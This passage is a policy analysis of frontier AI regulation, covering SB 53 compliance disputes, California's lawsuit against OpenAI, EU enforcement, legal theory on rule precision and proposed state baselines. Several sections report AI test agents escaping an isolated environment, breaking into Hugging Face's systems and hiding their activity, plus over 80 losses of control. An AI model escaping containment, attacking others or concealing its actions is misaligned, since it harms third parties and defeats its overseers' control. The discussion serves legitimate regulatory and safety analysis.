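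The 16 companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well without saying so publicly, since the companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. Some companies also build few models of their own, so they had little to protect. The scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues accepted a company's own description of its work as evidence. They also couldn't tell whether the commitments had changed what a company did.

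The wording of the promises made them easier to keep. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could have kept its promise without doing anything. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show that a company has met it.

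In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, a commitment that anyone could check. Some missed the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and took another six months to finish it, and several other signatories still had no framework when SaferAI's researchers graded the twelve that existed. The companies also made a more important promise, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. That promise is much harder to check because most of the published thresholds contained no numbers, so outsiders usually couldn't tell when a model had crossed one.

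### The first alleged breach of SB 53

SB 53 made promises like these legally binding on January 1, 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. On February 5, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard that the framework required.

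These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with high cybersecurity risk, and saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. That report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), also explains that OpenAI treated the model as high-risk for biology and applied the corresponding safeguards.

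The imaginary developer with the biology model could make a similar argument. Under its framework, a model past the 20-point threshold gets a filter. Suppose the model scores 25 points and the developer releases it without a filter, explaining in its release report that it had always meant the filter only for models that can also order laboratory supplies by themselves. The developer has kept its promise if a judge accepts that reading, and otherwise it broke the law on the day of the release. A judge will consider the question only if the Attorney General brings a case.

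OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by amending its framework before the release. SB 53 would have let it add the condition about independence without anyone's approval, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI had neither followed its framework nor updated it first, and said the original wording didn't seem ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

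The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. OpenAI used indirect tests and its own experts' judgment to assess how independently the model could work, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less advanced OpenAI model already had the best results in the world on tests of completing tasks independently. This casts doubt on OpenAI's conclusion but does not prove it wrong. When a framework has no rule for inconclusive tests, the developer resolves the uncertainty in its own favor.

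OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees the subject, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### An incident outside the reporting rules

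Her committee had called that hearing because of a much more serious event in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned what had happened only after Hugging Face reported the attack.

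OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53. At the hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The threshold is high partly because of the late amendments. According to a California Assembly analysis, they limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Nobody died or was injured in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents did hide some of their activity, but the act's rule on deceptive models excludes tests designed to provoke deception. That exclusion makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but much less sense once the agents in a test attack another company.

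Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents, which SB 53 didn't cover either. In each case, the company decided what the public would learn. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the attack. It had noticed irregularities as early as May, but it limited the groups to 18 days of activity. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards or its response had worked, so they could describe what the agents did but not judge whether OpenAI had followed its own rules.

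State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident. The bill would at least have required yearly outside audits, though an auditor who visits once a year could easily miss a problem that develops over a few weeks. Governor Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

OpenAI asked for an update to SB 53 on August 21. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it might not cover agents that take over the developer's own systems, even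 though these could be an earlier warning of the same danger. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal security.

### California sues under older laws

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing models despite evidence that it couldn't contain them. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to run these tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped.

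The state adds that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53, and IBTimes UK lists only the unfair competition and public nuisance claims. SB 53 was also oddly absent from the state's public statements before the suit. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), a press release from early October, names two recent laws on chatbots and AI toys that the office is ready to enforce, but not SB 53.

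The state could still use SB 53 in the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a state can show that a practice was unlawful by proving that it violated another statute. The reporting threshold wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't apply to the separate duty to follow a published framework. That framework must address models that get around oversight inside the company. If OpenAI made a firm promise in its framework about monitoring its tests and broke it, the state could cite the breach as an unlawful practice. Breaking an internal policy outside the framework would not violate SB 53.

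The older laws have advantages that probably explain the choice:

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | The developer broke its framework or another duty in the act | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | The conduct unreasonably harmed or endangered a considerable number of people |
| Misleading statements | Lawful if made in good faith and reasonable | Can be unlawful even without intent to deceive | Not the main issue |
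| Remedy | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation from each defendant, return of money, and court orders | Court orders to end the danger |

The remedies matter most here, because Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he describes, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The penalties are harder to compare with those under SB 53, because the total depends on how a court counts violations. The suit names two OpenAI entities, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single violation. If the court counted each misled customer, a million customers would bring the maximum to $5 billion.

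The Unfair Competition Law also weakens developers' incentive under SB 53 to be vague, because a vague assurance can still mislead people. If a company tells customers that it tests its models under close supervision, but hardly anyone supervises the tests, the state can argue that it deceived them, whatever its framework says. The company will probably reply that nobody takes such general language literally, and courts sometimes accept that defense.

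The nuisance claim could have the larger effect on who decides how careful a developer must be. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A judge ruling on that would have to decide how much risk OpenAI could reasonably impose on others, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. This would be an adequacy review by a court, but it would come after the damage, concern one company's past conduct, and depend on expert witnesses chosen by each side. Nuisance cases can also be slow. Local governments in California sued former makers of lead paint in 2000 and settled in 2019. A frontier model would be obsolete long before a case of that length ended.

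An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and developed a way to detect agents that depart from its instructions. The point about other labs has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its testing. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, and presented it as evidence of what capable agents can do without proper safeguards. Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth first.

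No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

The dispute over documents may show more about enforcement than the legal claims do. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. SB 53 does not provide for inspectors who could have examined OpenAI's tests directly. Even as Attorney General of the state where OpenAI has its headquarters, Bonta had to rely on subpoenas, and he says he still lacks a full list of incidents. Other states have fewer legal tools. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the attack, and most of those states have no frontier AI law.

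### Europe's first months of enforcement

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and other information from providers of general-purpose models without going to court, test the models itself and impose fines. It sent out requests for information in late August. These requests are not accusations, but a provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. The Commission does not appear to have found a breach or imposed a fine by mid-November.

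The lack of a decision is weak evidence that companies are complying, because three months is a short time for an investigation of this kind and enforcement for older models doesn't start until August 2027.

The attack on Hugging Face would be a difficult first case, and a company would certainly contest a penalty for it. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that the models were involved. This fits the attack much better than California's definition does. But the agents ran on experimental models, and it is unclear how far the duty extends to a model that a company has never sold in Europe. The attack also happened in July, when the duty to report serious incidents applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

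Incident reports under the code go to the AI Office, which generally has to keep them confidential. The office could therefore know of breaches that have not been made public. That may be enough for it to correct a company's behavior, but researchers have no way to find out how often European frameworks fail.

### Breaches that stay hidden

Outsiders have mostly learned of failures because a company disclosed them, an employee talked, or an accident affected someone else. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted this before the law took effect, noting that SB 53 has no systematic check on compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Midas Project could question the GPT-5.3-Codex release because OpenAI had published both a framework and a safety report that it could compare. If OpenAI had skipped a test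 but reported it as complete, the Midas Project could not have noticed from these documents.

A clean public record is therefore weak evidence that a developer follows its framework. Suppose the imaginary developer breaks its framework four times in a year, and outsiders have a one in ten chance of learning about each breach. The chance that they learn of none is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, so in most years the developer would look the same as a competitor that had kept every promise. If regular audits raised the chance of detecting each breach to one in two, the chance of missing all four would fall to about 6 percent. Illinois will require such audits from 2028.

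Comparisons between companies are unreliable because the number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how closely it monitors its tests. OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control, but a company that monitored less closely could have had 200 and reported five. If disclosure mainly brings lawsuits, companies also have a reason to monitor less closely and disclose less. A duty to report would reduce that problem if it covered near misses and applied to every developer. In the Carnegie report on SB 53, Ziosi and her co-authors write that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

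Employees can help show whether a developer followed its framework, since they know which tests took place. But SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover contractors, who may also know that a test was skipped or shortened.

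## How much the law should specify

When AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, SB 53 already required the company to describe how it managed models that get around oversight. The act did not require any particular degree of isolation. California could now add such a requirement, but it would have to decide how specific to make it. Developers and courts will argue about what the requirement means if it calls only for "reasonable" isolation, while a new kind of escape could make a list of required equipment obsolete.

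### What makes a rule precise

Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) divides precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone it addresses. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real case without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behavior the lawmaker wanted.

Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose a lawmaker wants pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. The lawmaker could write that in three ways:

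- Nobody may fly a commercial airplane after their sixtieth birthday.
- Nobody may fly one if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may fly one if they fall into a disqualifying category in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

The birthday rule is easy to understand, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and lets some dangerous pilots of 55 keep flying. The unreasonable-risk rule seems closer to the lawmaker's aim, though two examiners could disagree about the same pilot. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would be hard to use.

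Lawmakers have similar options for AI. A legal limit at the imaginary developer's 20-point line would resemble the birthday rule. New York's original ban on models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" resembled the second version. A table that combined a model's test score, the strength of its filter, and the type of customer who could use it would resemble the third.

Diver doubted that clever drafting could avoid these trade-offs. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60 would bring back the vagueness. An exception for pilots who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes would be clear but would test the wrong thing. Lawmakers could also add factors such as age and alertness to the unreasonable-risk rule, but that would help little unless they explained what each factor meant and how much it counted. SB 53's list of ten topics has much the same weakness.

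Fairness doesn't settle the choice either, because each quality serves a different moral aim. For example, transparent rules help officials treat similar people alike, while congruent rules produce the results the law is meant to achieve. Diver therefore suggested estimating the costs and benefits of each version and choosing the one with the greatest net benefit to society. By that test, an AI law might reasonably be exact about one topic and loose about another.

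### When to settle the content

Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that how detailed a law is and when someone supplies the detail are separate questions. A legislature can settle the content in advance, as it does with a speed limit, or it can tell drivers to go at a reasonable speed and let a court decide afterwards whether 70 miles an hour was too fast. Kaplow calls the first a rule and the second a standard. In AI policy, "vague duty" is a clearer name for the second, because a technical standard is almost the opposite and settles details in advance.

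Whether the law sets a specific rule or a vague duty, someone has to work out what good conduct is. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) explains the choice between them largely by the cost of getting that information. A rule costs more to write because the lawmaker has to do the research first, while a vague duty costs more to apply because companies have to guess what it requires and courts have to decide whether they guessed correctly.

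Suppose an exact rule on isolating test environments costs a state $6 million to research and write, and each application by a developer costs $50,000. A vague duty costs $500,000 to write, but each application costs $300,000 in expert advice and occasional lawsuits. The rule costs $5.5 million more at the start and saves $250,000 per application, so its total cost is lower after 22 applications.

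| Times someone applies the law | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the vague duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $6.6 million | $4.1 million |
| 22 | $7.1 million | $7.1 million |
| 120 | $12 million | $36.5 million |
| 25,000 | $1.26 billion | $7.5 billion |

The last row is roughly the number of facilities covered by the federal chemical safety rule, if each applied the law once. The first row is about the number of frontier developers. With so few developers to regulate, a state gets less use out of its research, which seems to favor the vague duty.

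Whether a specific rule costs less than a vague duty depends on how often people apply the law, and one developer may apply it many times. If each of 12 developers runs ten major rounds of testing a year, they apply the law 120 times in the first year, and the rule costs a third as much as the vague duty. The rule would still be cheaper if the state had to rewrite it from scratch every year. Vagueness makes more sense for a requirement that a developer meets once a year, such as reviewing its framework.

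The table also leaves out the harm the law is meant to prevent. If uncertainty about a vague duty leads one developer to isolate its tests badly, adding a 1 in 200 chance of a $1 billion disaster, the expected loss is $5 million. That is twice what the vague duty saves in the first row. A court can also clarify a vague duty only when it gets a case, which may be too late if the first case arises from a catastrophe. Courts could clarify the duty earlier if the state sued over near misses.

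SB 53 fits neither of Kaplow's categories well. Developers decide most of their frameworks' content in advance, and a court mainly interprets what they wrote. Kaplow's comparison is about when the law gets its content, so it can't by itself justify letting the regulated company supply that content.

### One requirement, written four ways

Isolation makes a good test because engineers understand it better than most AI safety problems. A legislature could write the requirement at four levels of precision:

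1. **Description:** The developer must describe how it isolates the environments in which it tests its models.
2. **Reasonable measures:** The developer must take reasonable measures to keep a model under test from reaching outside systems.
3. **Outcome:** No model under test may reach an outside system that the developer hasn't approved. Before each round of tests, an independent team must spend ten working days trying to get out, and fail.
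4. **Controls:** The developer must test its models on machines with no internet connection, load outside software only from copies that its staff have checked, record all network traffic, and keep someone on duty who can cut the power.

| Level | Who decides what is enough | What an inspector could check | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The developer | Whether a description exists and the developer follows it | It rarely becomes outdated, because it requires so little |
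| Reasonable measures | A court or agency, usually afterwards | Whether the measures compare well with other developers' | It can tighten as practice improves |
| Outcome | The legislature or an agency sets the result; the developer chooses the means | Whether the team failed to get out, and whether any model has since | The result stays relevant, but the test weakens as models improve |
| Controls | The legislature or an agency | Cables, software copies, traffic records and staff rosters | It becomes outdated as soon as a model finds a route the list omits |

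"Reasonable measures" would be the hardest term for an inspector to check. What counts as reasonable often depends on what other companies do, as Lawfare points out about another California AI law, so this duty has the same weakness as SB 53's reference to industry best practice. This could be a serious problem for isolation, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents of this kind in 2026. A developer whose tests leaked could have argued that its precautions were normal for the industry. Each developer also makes up a large part of a small industry, so by keeping its own precautions modest it can influence what a court later considers normal. An agency could prevent some of this by publishing guidance that doesn't depend on current practice.

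The outcome version avoids that comparison, but the ten-day trial shows only that one team failed to get out. A model that is better at hacking than the team might succeed. Inspectors would also have to check everything the model did, since it could leave the environment, copy something and return before the test ended. Similarly, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, said in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way.

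Inspectors can check the fourth version most easily, but a developer could install every control on the list and still leave a way out that the list doesn't cover. The list would also block some useful work, because developers need to know whether an agent behaves safely on the open web and can't fully test that on a machine with no connection. The European code is more flexible, letting a developer replace a listed security measure with an equivalent one. For isolation, it would probably be best for the law to state the required outcome, list a few default controls, and allow the same kind of substitution. That would be harder for biological thresholds, because experts agree less about what to measure.

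### China's numerical tests

China's requirements are much more exact, though they serve a different purpose. In February 2024, its national committee for cybersecurity standards published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. That standard took effect on November 1, 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but Chinese regulators expect public AI services to pass this kind of assessment before they launch.

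The 2024 document sets numerical tests for a model's answers and its training data:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | No more than 5 percent refused |
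| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent acceptable |

These numbers specify how large a test must be and what score passes, which most frontier frameworks leave open. The test for excessive refusals is a particularly good idea, because it stops a provider from passing the other tests with a model that refuses almost everything. But the numbers are less exact than they look, because someone still has to judge whether each answer is "acceptable", and the provider compiles its own question bank.

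The document mostly governs content. Its list of 31 risks includes threats to state power, discrimination, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. China uses such a list to control political speech. The scoring would also work poorly for catastrophic risks. If a model refuses 95 percent of requests for help with a weapon and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 20 times has about a 64 percent chance of getting help (1 − 0.95²⁰). China's experience shows that a state can write numerical AI tests and apply them to many providers, but it doesn't provide thresholds that California or the EU could copy.

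### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments first require developers to follow broad safety principles, then make the requirements more specific over time. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. Principles adapt better when a regulator doesn't yet know which behavior to require. The paper also recommends that governments closely supervise how developers follow the principles and urgently build up the regulator's expertise.

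The argument assumes that regulators understand frontier risks poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. These assumptions seemed reasonable in 2024 and still hold for detecting deception in a model. They are weaker for network isolation, background checks or encryption, which other industries have used for decades. On this approach, rules can become appropriate sooner for some topics than for others.

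SB 53 only partly resembles the first stage of this plan. A principle such as "keep catastrophic risk low" would require developers to achieve a result, and a regulator would judge whether they had. SB 53 doesn't require such a result or provide for close supervision. The later move to rules is not assured either. Ziosi and her co-authors expect California's early design choices to shape how the state manages risk for years.

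Principles without a competent supervisor could also leave developers guessing. ARI (2026) claimed in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If that is accurate, the government took content decisions away from developers without disclosing what it had decided, so developers could not know in advance what would satisfy officials, and the public could not tell whether officials treated companies alike.

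### The case for disclosure alone

The libertarian think tank Reason Foundation prefers a law that asks for information and otherwise leaves developers free to experiment. Its *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for avoiding rigid technical requirements and approval before release, because experts don't yet agree on standards for dangerous behavior. On this view, lawmakers should base rules on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones.

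The article's best evidence against precise rules is SB 53's computing threshold. It reports that algorithms have often doubled in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing, or about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, and the law would no longer cover it. A capability threshold could also become outdated if researchers find better ways to draw out what a model can do. This is a good reason to let an agency update thresholds quickly, but not to let developers choose them.

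Reason Foundation also has doubts about disclosure. Developers must file regular summaries of their internal risk assessments even when nothing has changed, and this could become a formality unless the state analyzes what it receives. If that happens, Reason Foundation concedes, legislators may turn to heavier regulation. By its own test, isolation now seems ready for a rule, since the escapes of 2026 demonstrated the risk. The case for waiting is stronger for dangers that nobody has yet observed.

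Some of SB 53's opponents wanted even less regulation, but not all of their objections supported that position. According to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025), OpenAI warned lawmakers that the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to a 1970 environmental law that sounded simple but led to long court battles over housing. An analyst writing for the trade group Chamber of Progress complained that the bill penalized missing paperwork "without clear standards", which is partly an argument for a more precise law. A company can prefer to have no duties at all, but it can't reasonably object both to vague duties and to every attempt to define them.

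OpenAI had shifted its position somewhat by June 2026, when it proposed a federal framework that would adopt the substance of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes this using OpenAI's own term, "reverse federalism", and notes that the plan would also strengthen the federal center that tests AI models. Adopting the substance of the state laws would leave the content of developers' frameworks open, as those laws do. ARI proposes instead that the federal government hold every covered developer's published framework to minimum standards. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but could not make them weaker than those standards allow.

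### California's proposed baselines

Governor Newsom had long acknowledged that SB 53 was limited, saying in a remark ARI quoted in 2025 that it "does a little, not enough". After the escapes, he ordered state agencies on September 18, 2026, to recommend changes to the law by November 16. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that some of the ideas, including the kill switch, came from the bill he had vetoed two years before. In the order, Newsom asked experts whether a kill switch was feasible but did not require one, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

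California's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The report's central proposal is for the state, "not companies themselves", to set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the accompanying press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar behind the idea of regulatory markets. The report follows that idea more closely than SB 813 did, because the state would set requirements and developers would need a verifier.

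Under the recommendations, the system would work roughly like this:

1. The state sets minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, with reference to national and international ones.
2. It licenses independent verifiers and can revoke the license of any that lose their independence or expertise.
3. The verifiers check each large developer throughout training, testing and release, with access to its staff and information, and the state sees their findings without redactions.
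4. A developer that can't show that it complies may have to do so before a court lets it develop its models further.
5. If a model poses an imminent danger and the developer doesn't act, the state can order an immediate shutdown.

If the state's baseline for biological risk were a 20-point limit, the imaginary developer could set its own limit at 15 but not at 60. The fourth step would matter just as much. Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, explains that the burden of proof would fall on the developer. The developer's 40-person trial was too small to show that the model was under the limit, so it would need a better trial or the filter.

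Developers would also have to report most serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and Wiblin says this would include any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. They would have to report how much computing power they use for automated AI research, and the state could cap it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the report covers only catastrophic risk, not other harms such as discrimination and job losses.

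The proposal specifies who should set the minimum but leaves much of the writing for later. Wiblin says the report cites with approval the work of Guidelight AI Standards, a group that has drafted possible requirements. A private group could therefore write the first version of the state's baselines, as industry experts often do for standards bodies, but a public authority would have to adopt the text and could change it. The legislature must also still decide who selects and pays the verifiers. The report suggests considering whether state officials should assign them.

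None of this is binding. The legislature returns on December 7, and a law it passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses. If the governor called a special session, a law passed there by a simple majority would take effect about three months after the session ended. Wiblin expects companies to challenge a strong law in court, most likely by arguing that it violates free speech, regulates conduct outside California, or denies them due process when the state orders a shutdown.

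Most of the published reactions were favorable, partly because the governor's office collected them. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promises to put "robust standards" and independent verification into law, though he doesn't mention the cap on automated research. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, praises combining government minimums with independent checks. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which once hoped to become a verifier, calls the report a detailed roadmap.

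Anthropic responded more warmly to the report than the industry usually does to state regulation, but it did not endorse the plan. Its chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the conversation on issues like independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for outside evaluators inside frontier companies. It is easier for developers to accept an evaluator than to let a state decide what the evaluator must find, and the baselines would take more control from developers than any other part of the plan.

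### Whether a government can do the job

The most serious objection to baselines is that governments may lack the people to write and enforce them. One example is the American federal government's center for testing AI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. By November, the center still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

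Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million, about eight times that of its American counterpart, CAISI. Divided among a dozen frontier developers, that is about $6.7 million each, compared with $830,000 for CAISI. Neither body is a regulator, so the comparison concerns only how well each government can test models. An agency that also had to write standards, answer legal challenges and supervise verifiers would need more money.

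A weak agency would write detailed rules poorly and might adopt whatever developers suggested, but it would also struggle to enforce vague duties. To decide whether a developer took "reasonable" measures, officials would have to understand its systems and argue with its experts in every case. Less specialized inspectors can check compliance with an exact control once someone has written it. Schuett and colleagues' plan requires close supervision from the start, so a shortage of expertise counts against principles as well as rules. Disclosure is the easiest to administer, though someone still has to read the reports.

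Supporters of baselines can reply that agencies will build expertise once the law requires them to use it. Legislatures rarely fund enforcement experts before there are rules to enforce, and specialists have more reason to join an agency if its decisions affect what developers must do. The cost is also small relative to the industry's revenue. A team of 50 specialists at $300,000 each, including overhead, would cost $15 million a year. If 12 developers split this equally, each would pay $1.25 million, or 0.25 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Illinois already plans to charge developers for administering its act.

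The argument that a legal mandate leads governments to develop expertise is only partly convincing. Britain built its AI institute without giving it the power to regulate, so a government can develop expertise before it has a mandate. The FAA had a mandate for decades and still lost track of Boeing's flight-control software. If a law creates duties without reliable funding, California could be left with standards that nobody can enforce.

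Private verifiers would reduce the number of officials needed, but they would draw on the same small group of experts. Wiblin, who supports the plan, says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth. Auditors also depend on the companies' goodwill. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that they are under "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the labs, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The state would still need enough experts of its own to notice when a verifier had become too lenient.

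California could begin with requirements that take less judgment to enforce, such as prompt incident reports and isolated test environments, and add capability thresholds once it has hired people who can defend the numbers in court. It has little time to prepare even for those first requirements. Newsom's order gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish its criteria for verifiers, so the agency may have to set their qualifications before the legislature decides what they will check.
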